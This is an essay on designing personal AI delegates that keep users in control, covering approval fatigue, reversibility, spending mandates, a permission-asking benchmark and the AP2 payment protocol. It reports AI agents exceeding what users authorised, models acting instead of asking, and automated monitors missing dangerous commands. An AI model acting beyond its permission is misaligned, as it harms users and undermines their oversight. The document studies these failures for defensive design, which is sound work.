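# Between asking and acting: ways an AI delegate can keep its user in control without constant interruption

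## Why asking and acting both fall short

A personal AI delegate is an AI system that acts for one person, for example by sending messages, booking appointments or buying things, partly based on its own prediction of what that person wants. Much of the evidence on how people supervise such systems comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Like coding agents, delegates for ordinary errands get instructions that don't cover every decision. A user who asks for a flight to Lisbon and a ride to the airport hasn't said whether to buy the €12 insurance policy offered on the booking page, so the delegate has to decide how to handle it.

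A delegate that is unsure can usually either ask the user immediately, which stops its work until the user decides, or go ahead on its best guess. Asking takes the user's attention, and guessing sometimes leads to a wrong purchase or a message the user would never have sent. Designers have other options that move the user's decision to a different moment, but how appealing those are depends on how badly asking and guessing work.

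### The ask-or-act threshold

The basic rule for choosing between asking and acting dates from 1999. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Horvitz, described LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that extended the Outlook mail program. LookOut scanned each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to add something to the calendar. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

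Horvitz derived the choice between doing nothing, asking and acting from expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if the user does not, so its expected utility is a straight line in p, the probability that the user wants the service. Asking is worse than acting if the user wants the service, because it interrupts them, but better than acting if they do not. The lines therefore cross at two thresholds. The system should do nothing when p is below the lower threshold, ask when p is between the two, and act when p is above the upper one.

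For a delegate the upper threshold matters most. Write L for the loss from a wrong action and c for the cost of an interruption, and suppose that the user's answer is always right. Asking then costs c every time, while acting costs (1 − p) × L on average. So the delegate should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

or in words, when the expected loss from a wrong action exceeds the cost of interrupting. A delegate that is 95% sure of an action, where a mistake would cost €40, faces an expected loss of €2. It should ask if the interruption costs the user less than that.

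Horvitz treated these costs as variable. He noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating more deeply on something else. His group also timed how long people spent on a message before they were ready for help with the calendar. This time rose with the length of the message, so the group made LookOut wait longer before offering help with longer messages. This early work therefore already included asking later, though the delay was only a few seconds.

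The weak point is the assumption that the user's answer is always right. Horvitz's notation can account for careless answers, since the value of asking about an unwanted action drops if the user tends to click yes. He had little reason to dwell on this with LookOut, because a careless yes produced a draft appointment that the user could edit or close. A careless yes matters more when a delegate asks about a payment, and if that is its fortieth question of the day, the user may answer without looking.

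### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in the coding agent Claude Code, which asked before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of the prompts.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the problem to the demands of supervising an agent. The user has to pursue their own goal, judge each step, foresee its consequences and remember what the agent has already done, all from material that the agent produces faster than anyone can review it. Under that load, people fall back on quick, routine judgements. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on Bainbridge's 1983 observation about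 industrial automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when something goes wrong. On that view, people who use a delegate that is nearly always right learn not to check it. Theirs is a position paper, though, and reports no measurements of these effects.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the largest experiment. By then, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern routine commands and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. These users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything.

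To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, a second model that reviews the agent's actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed.

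As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog, the check still misses 11%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, so 110 got past both.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

This result calls for caution. The study comes from the vendor, Anthropic, which published it in the announcement that made the automated check the default. It covers only coding. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in a session rather than tracking the same person as they tired.

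The planted commands also suited the check, because Anthropic built it to stop destructive actions. Anthropic's earlier post reported a test on 52 real actions where Claude exceeded what the user had authorized, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. A personal delegate has to make similar judgments about permission all day, and Anthropic warned that the check does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

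Some evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic re-graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the automated check. Users could choose their own mode and a model did the grading, so this shows only an association. I would not apply the 13.6% figure to the average user, because people may well catch more when the files are their own, and nobody has measured how much more.

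Tired users also turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, someone suffered confirmed harm; the rest describe attacks or weaknesses. Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports fall under both). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

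These counts show how review fails but not how often, because people tend to post about disasters and not about uneventful sessions. In many of the 80 cases, a more attentive reviewer would have made no difference, because no question ever reached a reviewer. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described losses that were at least partly permanent.

Less visibly, fatigue also distorts what the delegate learns. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A delegate that estimates p from past approvals would count fifty approvals given out of fatigue as endorsements. Its estimate of p would rise, and under Horvitz's rule it would ask less often about actions that nobody had checked.

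### What a question is worth

In an invented example, a delegate takes 100 actions a month for its user, and 5 of them are wrong. Each wrong action costs €40. Answering an immediate question takes €1 worth of the user's attention. The user's catch rate, the share of wrong actions they notice when they get the chance, is 60%.

If the delegate always acts, it makes five errors at €40 each, which cost €200 for the month. If it always asks, the questions cost €100 and the user still misses two of the five errors, which adds €80 for a total of €180. With a perfect reviewer the total would have been €100, so inattention removes four fifths of the benefit of asking.

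Adding the catch rate r to the rule gives a corrected version. The delegate should ask when

r × (1 − p) × L > c

Here the expected loss is €2 per action and a question costs €1, so asking is cheaper than acting only if the user catches more than 50% of the errors. Below that, the user pays for the questions and for most of the errors.

The 60% guess is very close to what Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found among people without software backgrounds. In one arm of that study, 34 participants supervised a simulated day of errands and approved or denied each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested, and participants blocked 59.6% of them. This figure may understate how well participants caught unwanted actions. Thirty of the 96 overreach approvals were for a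 phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which plenty of people might have been glad of, and without that item the blocking rate rises to 68%. On the other hand, the rate might be lower in ordinary use, because more than a third of the study's actions were overreach and the session took about 11 minutes, so participants had much to find and little time to get tired.

A second experiment produced results on both sides of the break-even point. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval screen showed. People caught 45% of the unsafe requests when the screen showed a short description of the next action, and 76% when it showed the user's original limits and the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps. The analysis was exploratory, and a real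 delegate is unlikely to be wrong half the time.

At these catch rates, always asking in the invented example would cost €210 a month with the plain screen and €148 with the better one. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would cost €273, compared with €200 for never asking.

The median decision took 33 seconds with the better screen, compared with 16 with the plain prompt. If the cost of a question rose in proportion to reading time, 100 questions would cost about €204, more than all five errors combined, so even a perfect reviewer would not be worth consulting every time. That assumption is pessimistic, because part of the cost of an interruption is losing one's train of thought, which happens however short the prompt is.

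Users also sometimes refuse actions they should approve, which reduces the benefit of asking. In Yan's study, participants who had to approve or deny each action approved 94.1% of the actions the task required and refused the rest. At that rate, the user in the invented example would block five or six good actions a month, and asking would lose its €20 advantage if each refusal cost the user more than about €3.60.

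When an error would cost more than about €147, asking is worthwhile even if the user catches only 13.6% of errors. A delegate about to transfer a rental deposit should therefore ask even a distracted user. But the user would still miss 86% of the wrong transfers, so asking can be better than acting and still leave the user with very little control.

The catch rate also depends on how many questions the delegate asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of questions, then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 questions, the safest policy sent 64% of the test actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not based on human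 data. Still, Anthropic's figures for early and late prompts point in the same direction, and the 60% in the example is best read as the catch rate of someone who gets 100 questions a month. The same person might do better with 20.

### When the user says nothing

Often the user doesn't answer at all, because they are asleep or on a plane, or because they never saw the message. Every delegate therefore needs a default that determines whether the action proceeds, waits or lapses when no answer comes.

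If the user ignored a question from LookOut, the program waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want the service. It then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and the offer lapsed. In Claude Code, if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks the user, or ends the process if there is no screen on which to ask.

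Each default suits a different kind of action. Letting an action proceed treats silence as consent, which is tolerable for a calendar reminder but alarming for a payment. Waiting is safe when nothing is urgent, but the delegate stalls and the hotel may fill up in the meantime. Letting the request lapse prevents unwanted actions, but also wanted ones. If the user in the example answers only half the questions and unanswered actions proceed, the effective catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, and 3.5 of the five errors go through on average instead of two.

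One response is to have software, rather than the user, check the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this automated check is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. On 22 October 2026, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The check can decide which actions deserve a human's attention, but it cannot supply a preference that the user has never expressed.

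The other response is to change when the user decides. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied already do this informally. They set limits beforehand, watch some of the work as it happens and review the results afterwards. Five designs turn these habits into procedures a delegate can follow.

| Design | When the user decides | What happens on silence | What attention it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
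| Standing mandate: authority for a class of actions, with limits such as a price cap or an expiry date | Before the actions arise | Actions within the limits proceed; others wait or lapse | A longer sitting at the start, then occasional renewals |
| Draft for approval: finished work that the delegate holds back | After the work, before it takes effect | The draft waits, or lapses at a deadline | A reading of each draft |
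| Periodic review: a set time for saved-up questions | At the appointed time, several questions together | The questions wait for the next review or lapse | One block of time on a schedule |
| Undo window: a stated period for cancelling or reversing an action | Shortly before or after the action takes effect | The action proceeds or stands | A glance at each notice, and a quick response to a wrong one |
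| After-the-fact notice: a report with no promise of reversal | After the action, about repairs and future conduct | The action stands | A reading of each report |

With an undo window or an after-the-fact notice, a user who never checks ends up with the same €200 of errors as with a delegate that never asks. A standing mandate also lets the delegate act without a reply from the user, but its price cap applies even when nobody is checking. With drafts and saved-up questions, the delegate waits for the user, so if the user stays away for a month, it avoids mistakes on those tasks but finishes none of them.

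## First step: sorting the delegate's actions

Which of the five designs suits an action depends on what a mistake would do and how long the user has to catch it. An undo window is useless for a message the recipient has already read, and a Sunday review comes too late for a fare that expires on Friday. Whoever sets up a delegate therefore has to sort its actions before choosing designs, and five questions do most of the work:

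1. Can the user reverse the action, offset it with a second action, or do neither?
2. Does it affect other people?
3. Is there a deadline, either for acting or for reversing?
4. How large is the worst plausible loss?
5. What does the delegate lack: a fact, a preference or permission?

The delegate first checks whether an action can be reversed, because if it can, the user can still decide afterward. It then checks whether the action involves other people, a deadline or a large possible loss, since any of these can change whether the user can still decide later. The delegate also identifies what it lacks, which determines what the user has to supply.

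### Reversing, offsetting or neither

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five reversibility classes and suggests a policy for each. The table adds an everyday example.

| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a calendar | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Moving a private file to another folder | Act, then notify |
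| R2, compensable | A known second action at a limited cost | Buying a refundable ticket | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help, or effort without a clear limit | Cancelling a dental appointment that only the receptionist can reinstate | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending a message that the recipient then reads | Never act without explicit authorisation |

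R1 applies only if someone has recorded the full earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of the delegate's actions may preserve the earlier state, but it doesn't let the user restore it.

Researchers disagree most clearly about sent messages. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate apps through the screen, likewise holds that a cancellation message can offset an erroneous notification. Waghmare and Sufi, however, classify content delivered to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, also give external side effects the lowest possible score.

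The two rules differ in what has to be restored. Zhai and colleagues require only that the world end up in a state the user can accept. If the delegate told a friend that dinner was at seven instead of eight, a correction achieves that. Under Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rule, it matters whether an outsider has learned something, and no correction makes an employer forget that an employee is looking for another job. The strict rule is the better default for a personal delegate, because applying the lenient one means predicting how each recipient will react. A user who finds the strict rule too restrictive can still authorise routine messages to friends in advance.

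Kang and colleagues use a score from 0 to 1 instead of classes. For each action, a person who knows the tools writes down what would undo it and gives that entry a confidence weight w. An action with an exact inverse scores w. If the inverse works only under some condition, the action scores w while the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a second action can offset it at a loss, such as a cancellation fee, the score is

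w × (1 − loss)

where the loss is a number from 0 to just under 1. Irreversible actions score 0. A plan gets the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80.

Suppose w is 0.95 for buying a train ticket. If the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the purchase scores 0.855 and goes through. If the fee counts as a loss of 0.2, the purchase scores 0.76 and the system blocks it. If the plan also includes emailing the itinerary to a friend, the whole plan scores 0.

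Judging a task by its weakest step ensures that one dangerous step is not overlooked because the other nine are harmless. The reversibility ratio proposed by Zhai and colleagues, which has a different purpose, is the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. A task with nine harmless tools and one that transfers money therefore scores 0.9. A high ratio is evidence that the agent can usually absorb a change of plan, but it does not justify allowing the transfer.

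Kang and colleagues tested their blocking rule with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks. The two strongest did worse on those tasks and much worse in retail, where one fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores measure task success, not prevented harm, but they suggest that reversibility alone is a poor basis for refusing, probably because the rule doesn't take into account whether the customer asked for the action.

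### Why the tool's name is not enough

A delegate may have a single tool called "send". The user can delete a packing list it sends to her own address, but she can't take back a resignation letter it sends to her employer. An action's class therefore has to depend on the recipient and the content as well as the tool.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on timing. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) started with three categories for phone actions: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. After workshops with 12 experts, they concluded that these categories were too simple. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message for only a couple of minutes. An order is easy to cancel before it ships and much harder afterwards. Even a successful reversal can leave something behind, such as a confirmation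 email.

Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems when they tested recovery procedures. They typed text into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor came back in none of the three. In another test, they restored a file to its state before the agent's edit. This worked if nobody had changed the file since, but if someone had, restoring it erased their work in all eight cases. An action that is reversible at first may therefore become irreversible later.

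### How accurate is automatic sorting?

Waghmare and Sufi do not report how often their classifications are correct, and neither do Kang and colleagues. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier passed all 738 of its rule checks, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the result shows only that the software follows those rules.

Their registry assigns draft classes to 536 tools. Sufi reviewed a sample and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry, 67 put the tool in a harder class, and 6 put it in an easier one. The 51% isn't an accuracy rate either, because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Disagreement was greatest for the tools classed as restorable in the registry, which matter most for a delegate because the suggested policy lets it use them first and report afterwards. Sufi kept one of these 31 tools in that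 class and moved the other 30 to harder ones.

Tool makers also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into classes, 118 of 481 differed from the registry's. Relying on the labels would have skipped approval for 20 tools that needed it according to the registry, and required it for 41 that didn't.

Language models can judge each action in context, but the evidence on how well they do this is old. Zhang and colleagues tested several models on about 1,570 recorded phone actions. Giving a model their taxonomy improved its estimate of an action's overall impact, but the models were still unreliable on the subtler categories and tended to overestimate impact.

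If the sorting works, few actions may need close attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by agents appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could validate its labels only in part. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so a delegate that mostly sends messages and buys things would probably have a higher share. Even at five times the rate, only about four in 100 actions would be irreversible, few enough to read carefully. Until better accuracy figures exist, a delegate should assume that any action it can't classify is irreversible, which is also Waghmare and Sufi's default.

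### Other people, deadlines and the worst loss

Actions that affect other people are harder to reverse because those people react. A guest who hears that dinner is off may make other plans and be unable to come if the dinner is reinstated. Zhang and colleagues added effects on others to their taxonomy for this reason, noting that a recipient can't unsee sensitive information and may think differently of the sender.

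Deadlines come in two kinds. A deadline for acting, such as the end of a sale, rules out any design that would make the delegate wait past it. A deadline for reversing, such as the last day for free cancellation, protects users only if they check before it passes. If the delegate makes a booking on Monday, free cancellation ends on Wednesday, and the user checks its purchases only on Sundays, the booking is in practice irreversible.

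Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much the user could lose, so the worst loss needs its own question. A €3 tip is irreversible, but few people would want to be asked about it. A refundable €2,000 hotel booking can push a credit card over its limit and make the next payment fail before the refund arrives.

### Facts, preferences and permission

A delegate lacks a fact if the user asks it to archive the final report and there are two files with that name. It lacks a preference if it has found two suitable trains and doesn't know which the user prefers. It lacks permission if it knows what to do but the user hasn't authorised the action.

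Each gap has a different remedy. The delegate can often look up a missing fact or ask someone other than the user. A preference has to come from the user, who can state it months ahead or express it by correcting a draft. Permission also has to come from the user, and before the action, but the user can grant it for many actions at once.

Only a small share of a coding agent's stops are requests for permission. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 Claude Code turns by the reason the agent stopped. In 35% it offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it needed diagnostic information or test results, and in 11% it asked for approval. A yes-or-no prompt would have suited only the requests for approval.

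*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models know when to ask. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model must act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse for another reason, such as harm. There is no separate response for a missing preference. The core of the test is 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature: whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or whether others will see the result. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the Trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

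Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149. Ten models then judged every scenario five times. Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and the last column shows those results. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Agreed with the students | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
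|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4 | 20.2 | 29.0 | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9 | 25.3 | 23.5 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7 | 36.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 40.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4 | 43.8 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 41.5 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7 | 38.5 | 26.7 | 23.4 | 5.7 |
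| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1 | 54.8 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5 | 55.3 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 | 58.8 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

Always asking would have agreed with the students 48% of the time. For nine of the ten models, acting too readily was the more common error. The models had trouble with permission but rarely overlooked a missing fact. In the 12 scenarios that clearly left one out, they asked for it every time.

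However, a high score does not show good judgement. A simple rule Pochampally wrote to look for risky words agreed with the students more often than eight of the models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the best score, but raising the stakes never changed how often it acted.

The models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't asked for the action, the largest effect of any factor. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and letting other people see the result made almost no difference. The visibility scenarios may have been too mild to show an effect, since the students would also have acted in all of them. The effects of stakes and reversibility are rough estimates because some of the pairs testing them changed more than one thing.

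Every model asked less often when it had to do the task itself. The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. For example, the task version doesn't show the model a proposed action. Still, a delegate that gives cautious answers in a test may act without asking.

When a model did ask, Pochampally always replied with the same approval. After a plain permission question, the model went ahead in 97.5% of cases. When the question offered alternatives, it went ahead in 65%, even though "yes" doesn't choose between two options. A delegate that lacks a preference should therefore present the options as separate choices.

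The students are a small and unusual group, and the scenarios are synthetic, so the scores are weak evidence of what users in general want. A follow-up test is more useful for someone setting up a delegate. When a written rule specified whether to act or ask, the three models chose correctly in 97% to 100% of cases. That is a reason to write the sorting down as rules rather than leave it to the model's judgement, though someone still has to get the rules right.

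### Eight actions from one week

Ana is an invented user whose delegate faces eight actions in a week. A standing mandate suits an action if she can state the limits in advance and accept the worst loss within them. An undo window requires that the action can actually be reversed and that she has enough time to notice. Questions can be saved up if they can wait for her next review, and after-the-fact notice suits only actions whose losses she could live with.

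| Action | Reverse, offset or neither | Other people and deadlines | Worst loss | What is missing | Designs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her calendar to find a free evening | No effect | None | None | Nothing | Standing mandate |
| Move last year's receipts to an archive | Reverse | None | Time spent searching | Preference: which folder | Standing mandate, undo window, after-the-fact notice |
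| Email a packing list to her own address | Reverse | None | A cluttered inbox | Nothing | Standing mandate, after-the-fact notice |
| Buy a €60 train ticket, refundable until Thursday | Offset | The fare rises tonight | €60 | Preference: which train | Standing mandate with a price cap, undo window |
| Move Friday's meeting with two colleagues | Offset | The colleagues may rearrange their day | A missed meeting | Permission | Draft for approval, standing mandate for routine meetings |
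| Cancel a streaming subscription she rarely uses | Offset | It renews in 12 days | A higher price if she rejoins | Preference: whether she still wants it | Periodic review, draft for approval |
| Email her employer to ask for a week's leave | Neither | The employer; due on Friday | Her standing at work | Permission, and a preference about dates | Draft for approval |
| Transfer a €900 deposit to a new landlord | Neither | The landlord; due tomorrow | €900 | Permission, and a fact: the right account | Draft for approval, with an immediate question if she doesn't respond |

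The packing list and the leave request use the same email tool but allow different designs. The meeting is a borderline case. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action that merely triggers notifications by whether the underlying change is recoverable, which would make the meeting restorable. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. The table classifies the meeting more strictly because a second notice does little for a colleague who has already swapped a shift to attend.

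The delegate can guess which train Ana prefers, since she can easily reverse the ticket purchase until Thursday. She has to see the notice before then. For the deposit, the delegate should check the account number against the lease before it asks Ana to approve the payment, because she could miss an error and send €900 to the wrong person.

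## Agreeing standing mandates and budgets in advance

If Ana gives her delegate a standing mandate to buy refundable train tickets for up to €70 each, it can buy the €60 ticket before tonight's fare rise even if she is asleep. The same mandate also covers many later purchases. This works only if the limits hold when she isn't watching and she is willing to make decisions before they come up. Engineers know a good deal about enforcing limits, but getting people to set useful ones has proved harder.

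### The parts of a mandate

| Part | What the user decides | Ana's mandate for train tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which actions, and with whom | Refundable second-class tickets from the national rail company, for trips already in her calendar |
| Cap per action | The most that one action may cost | €70 |
| Total budget | The most that all the actions together may cost | €200 a month |
| Expiry | When the authority ends by itself | 31 December |
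| Revocation | How she can end it sooner | A switch in her bank's app |
| Edge | What happens to an action outside the limits | The delegate asks; if she doesn't answer, it doesn't buy |

A cap and a budget guard against different failures. A delegate stuck in a loop might try to buy ten €65 tickets, each under the cap, but the €200 budget would stop it after three. With a budget but no cap, it could spend the whole €200 on one ticket.

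Limits can apply to things other than money. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes six ceilings for an agent's working session, including ones on irreversible effects, on the sensitivity of the data it handles and on how far it can pass its authority to other agents. The agent cannot renegotiate these ceilings, and any agent it hands part of a task to gets the same ceilings or lower ones. Ana could, for example, limit her delegate to three messages a week to people she has never written to.

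The scope also has to account for combinations of actions. Muruaga gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. Either permission may be reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent leak the documents. For Ana, the risky pair might be reading her bank statements and filling in forms on unfamiliar websites.

An expiry date protects users who forget what they have authorised. A mandate that Ana wrote for a month of flat-hunting shouldn't still allow deposits a year later. She can also revoke it early, but only if the revocation reaches whatever enforces the limit. If she just tells the delegate in a chat and her bank still honours the mandate, she is relying on the delegate to obey.

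*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a "delegation envelope" within which the agent acts alone. At the boundary it asks, and outside it the agent either passes the decision to someone with authority or does nothing. In one example, the agent rearranges a business trip after a meeting moves. It can act alone, for instance by placing a hold on a new fare, if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra fare is at most 200. It asks if the increase is close to that cap, and it needs approval for any international trip. If it cannot get a decision, it releases the hold.

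Armesto and Kolb offer a framework but no experiments. Still, asking the user near the boundary solves a practical problem, because a hard cap of €70 treats a €71 ticket the same as a €700 one.

### How high to set the cap

Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s as the problem of optimal delegation. Holmström, in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), considered someone who relies on a better-informed agent with somewhat different preferences and cannot use payments to align those preferences with their own. That person can still restrict which decisions the agent may take. Melumad and Shibano (1991) found the best restriction for a simple case that fits a spending cap well.

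Suppose Ana's ideal spend on a gift depends on the occasion and is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €100. The delegate knows the occasion but, left to itself, would always spend €20 more than her ideal. Her loss is the square of the gap between the amount spent and her ideal, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

Write the amounts as fractions of €100, with b for the overspend and k for the cap. If Ana's ideal spend is below k − b, the cap has no effect and she loses b². If her ideal is above k − b, the delegate spends exactly k. Averaging over all occasions gives an expected loss of

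(k − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − k)³] / 3

This is smallest when (1 − k)² = b², so the best cap is

k = 1 − b

With b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, or €80. It reduces the expected loss by 27%, from 0.040 without a cap to about 0.029.

The cap takes effect when Ana's ideal is between €60 and €100. On those occasions she would spend €80 on average, which is what the delegate spends. On cheaper occasions the cap has no effect, and the delegate still overspends by €20. Those occasions account for 0.024 of the remaining 0.029.

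| Cap | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| €50 | 0.056 |
| €60 | 0.040 |
| €70 | 0.032 |
| €80 | 0.029 |
| €90 | 0.031 |
| €100 | 0.035 |
| None | 0.040 |

Setting the cap €10 too high or too low makes little difference. But a €60 cap is no better than having none, and a €50 cap is worse than none, because the delegate then buys cheap gifts for occasions that matter. A user who doesn't know how much the delegate tends to overspend should therefore start with a high cap and lower it as evidence comes in.

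The best cap also depends on how closely the delegate's preferences match the user's. If the delegate overspends by €10, the best cap rises to €90. If it overspends by €50, the best cap is €50 and always takes effect, so Ana might as well fix the amount herself. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal Delegation* (2008) extended the theory well beyond this case. It gave conditions under which the best restriction is a single unbroken range of permitted decisions, such as any amount up to a cap, and showed that these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

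The model assumes that the delegate knows what Ana would want to spend, but an AI delegate is often unsure. It also assumes that the delegate can always spend exactly the capped amount. That works for gifts, but an €80 cap on an €85 train ticket either blocks the purchase or sends it back to the user. A cap also doesn't stop a delegate from buying the wrong thing at a reasonable price.

### One purchase with the user absent

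The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google started it in 2025 and describes its transfer to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards association, in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The Alliance lists purchases made without the user present as a key addition in version 0.2.

Version 0.2 of AP2 has a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it pays. Each is "open" while it contains only the user's limits and "closed" once it refers to a specific purchase. Older copies of the documentation use the names Intent, Cart and Payment Mandate.

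AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition trainers at $199. With the user absent, the purchase goes like this:

1. The user asks for the trainers. The Shopping Agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, which names the product and the shop, and an open Payment Mandate, which limits the payment to $200 and to the same shop.
2. A Trusted Surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the user both drafts. The user confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check, and the Trusted Surface signs the mandates. They expire after an hour. The user can now leave.
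3. The agent fills a cart, and the Merchant sends back a signed checkout for $199.
4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that exact checkout. Both open mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the Credential Provider, such as a digital wallet. The Credential Provider checks the $199 payment against the limits and issues a payment token.
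6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the Merchant, which checks the product and the shop against the limits and starts the payment.
7. The Merchant Payment Processor checks the Payment Mandates again and signs a Payment Receipt. The Merchant signs a Checkout Receipt.

The agent chooses what to put in the cart, but other parties check whether the purchase is within the limits. AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires them to check with deterministic code, ordinary software that always gives the same output for the same input. The reason is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. AP2 assumes nobody can prevent such attacks and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

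If the price rises to $205, the mandate no longer covers the purchase and the attempt ends in an error. If the Merchant cannot tell whether a purchase meets the limits, it can return a different error that brings the user back to approve the exact cart. The Merchant can also require this approval when the request is too vague, such as when it doesn't identify a specific product.

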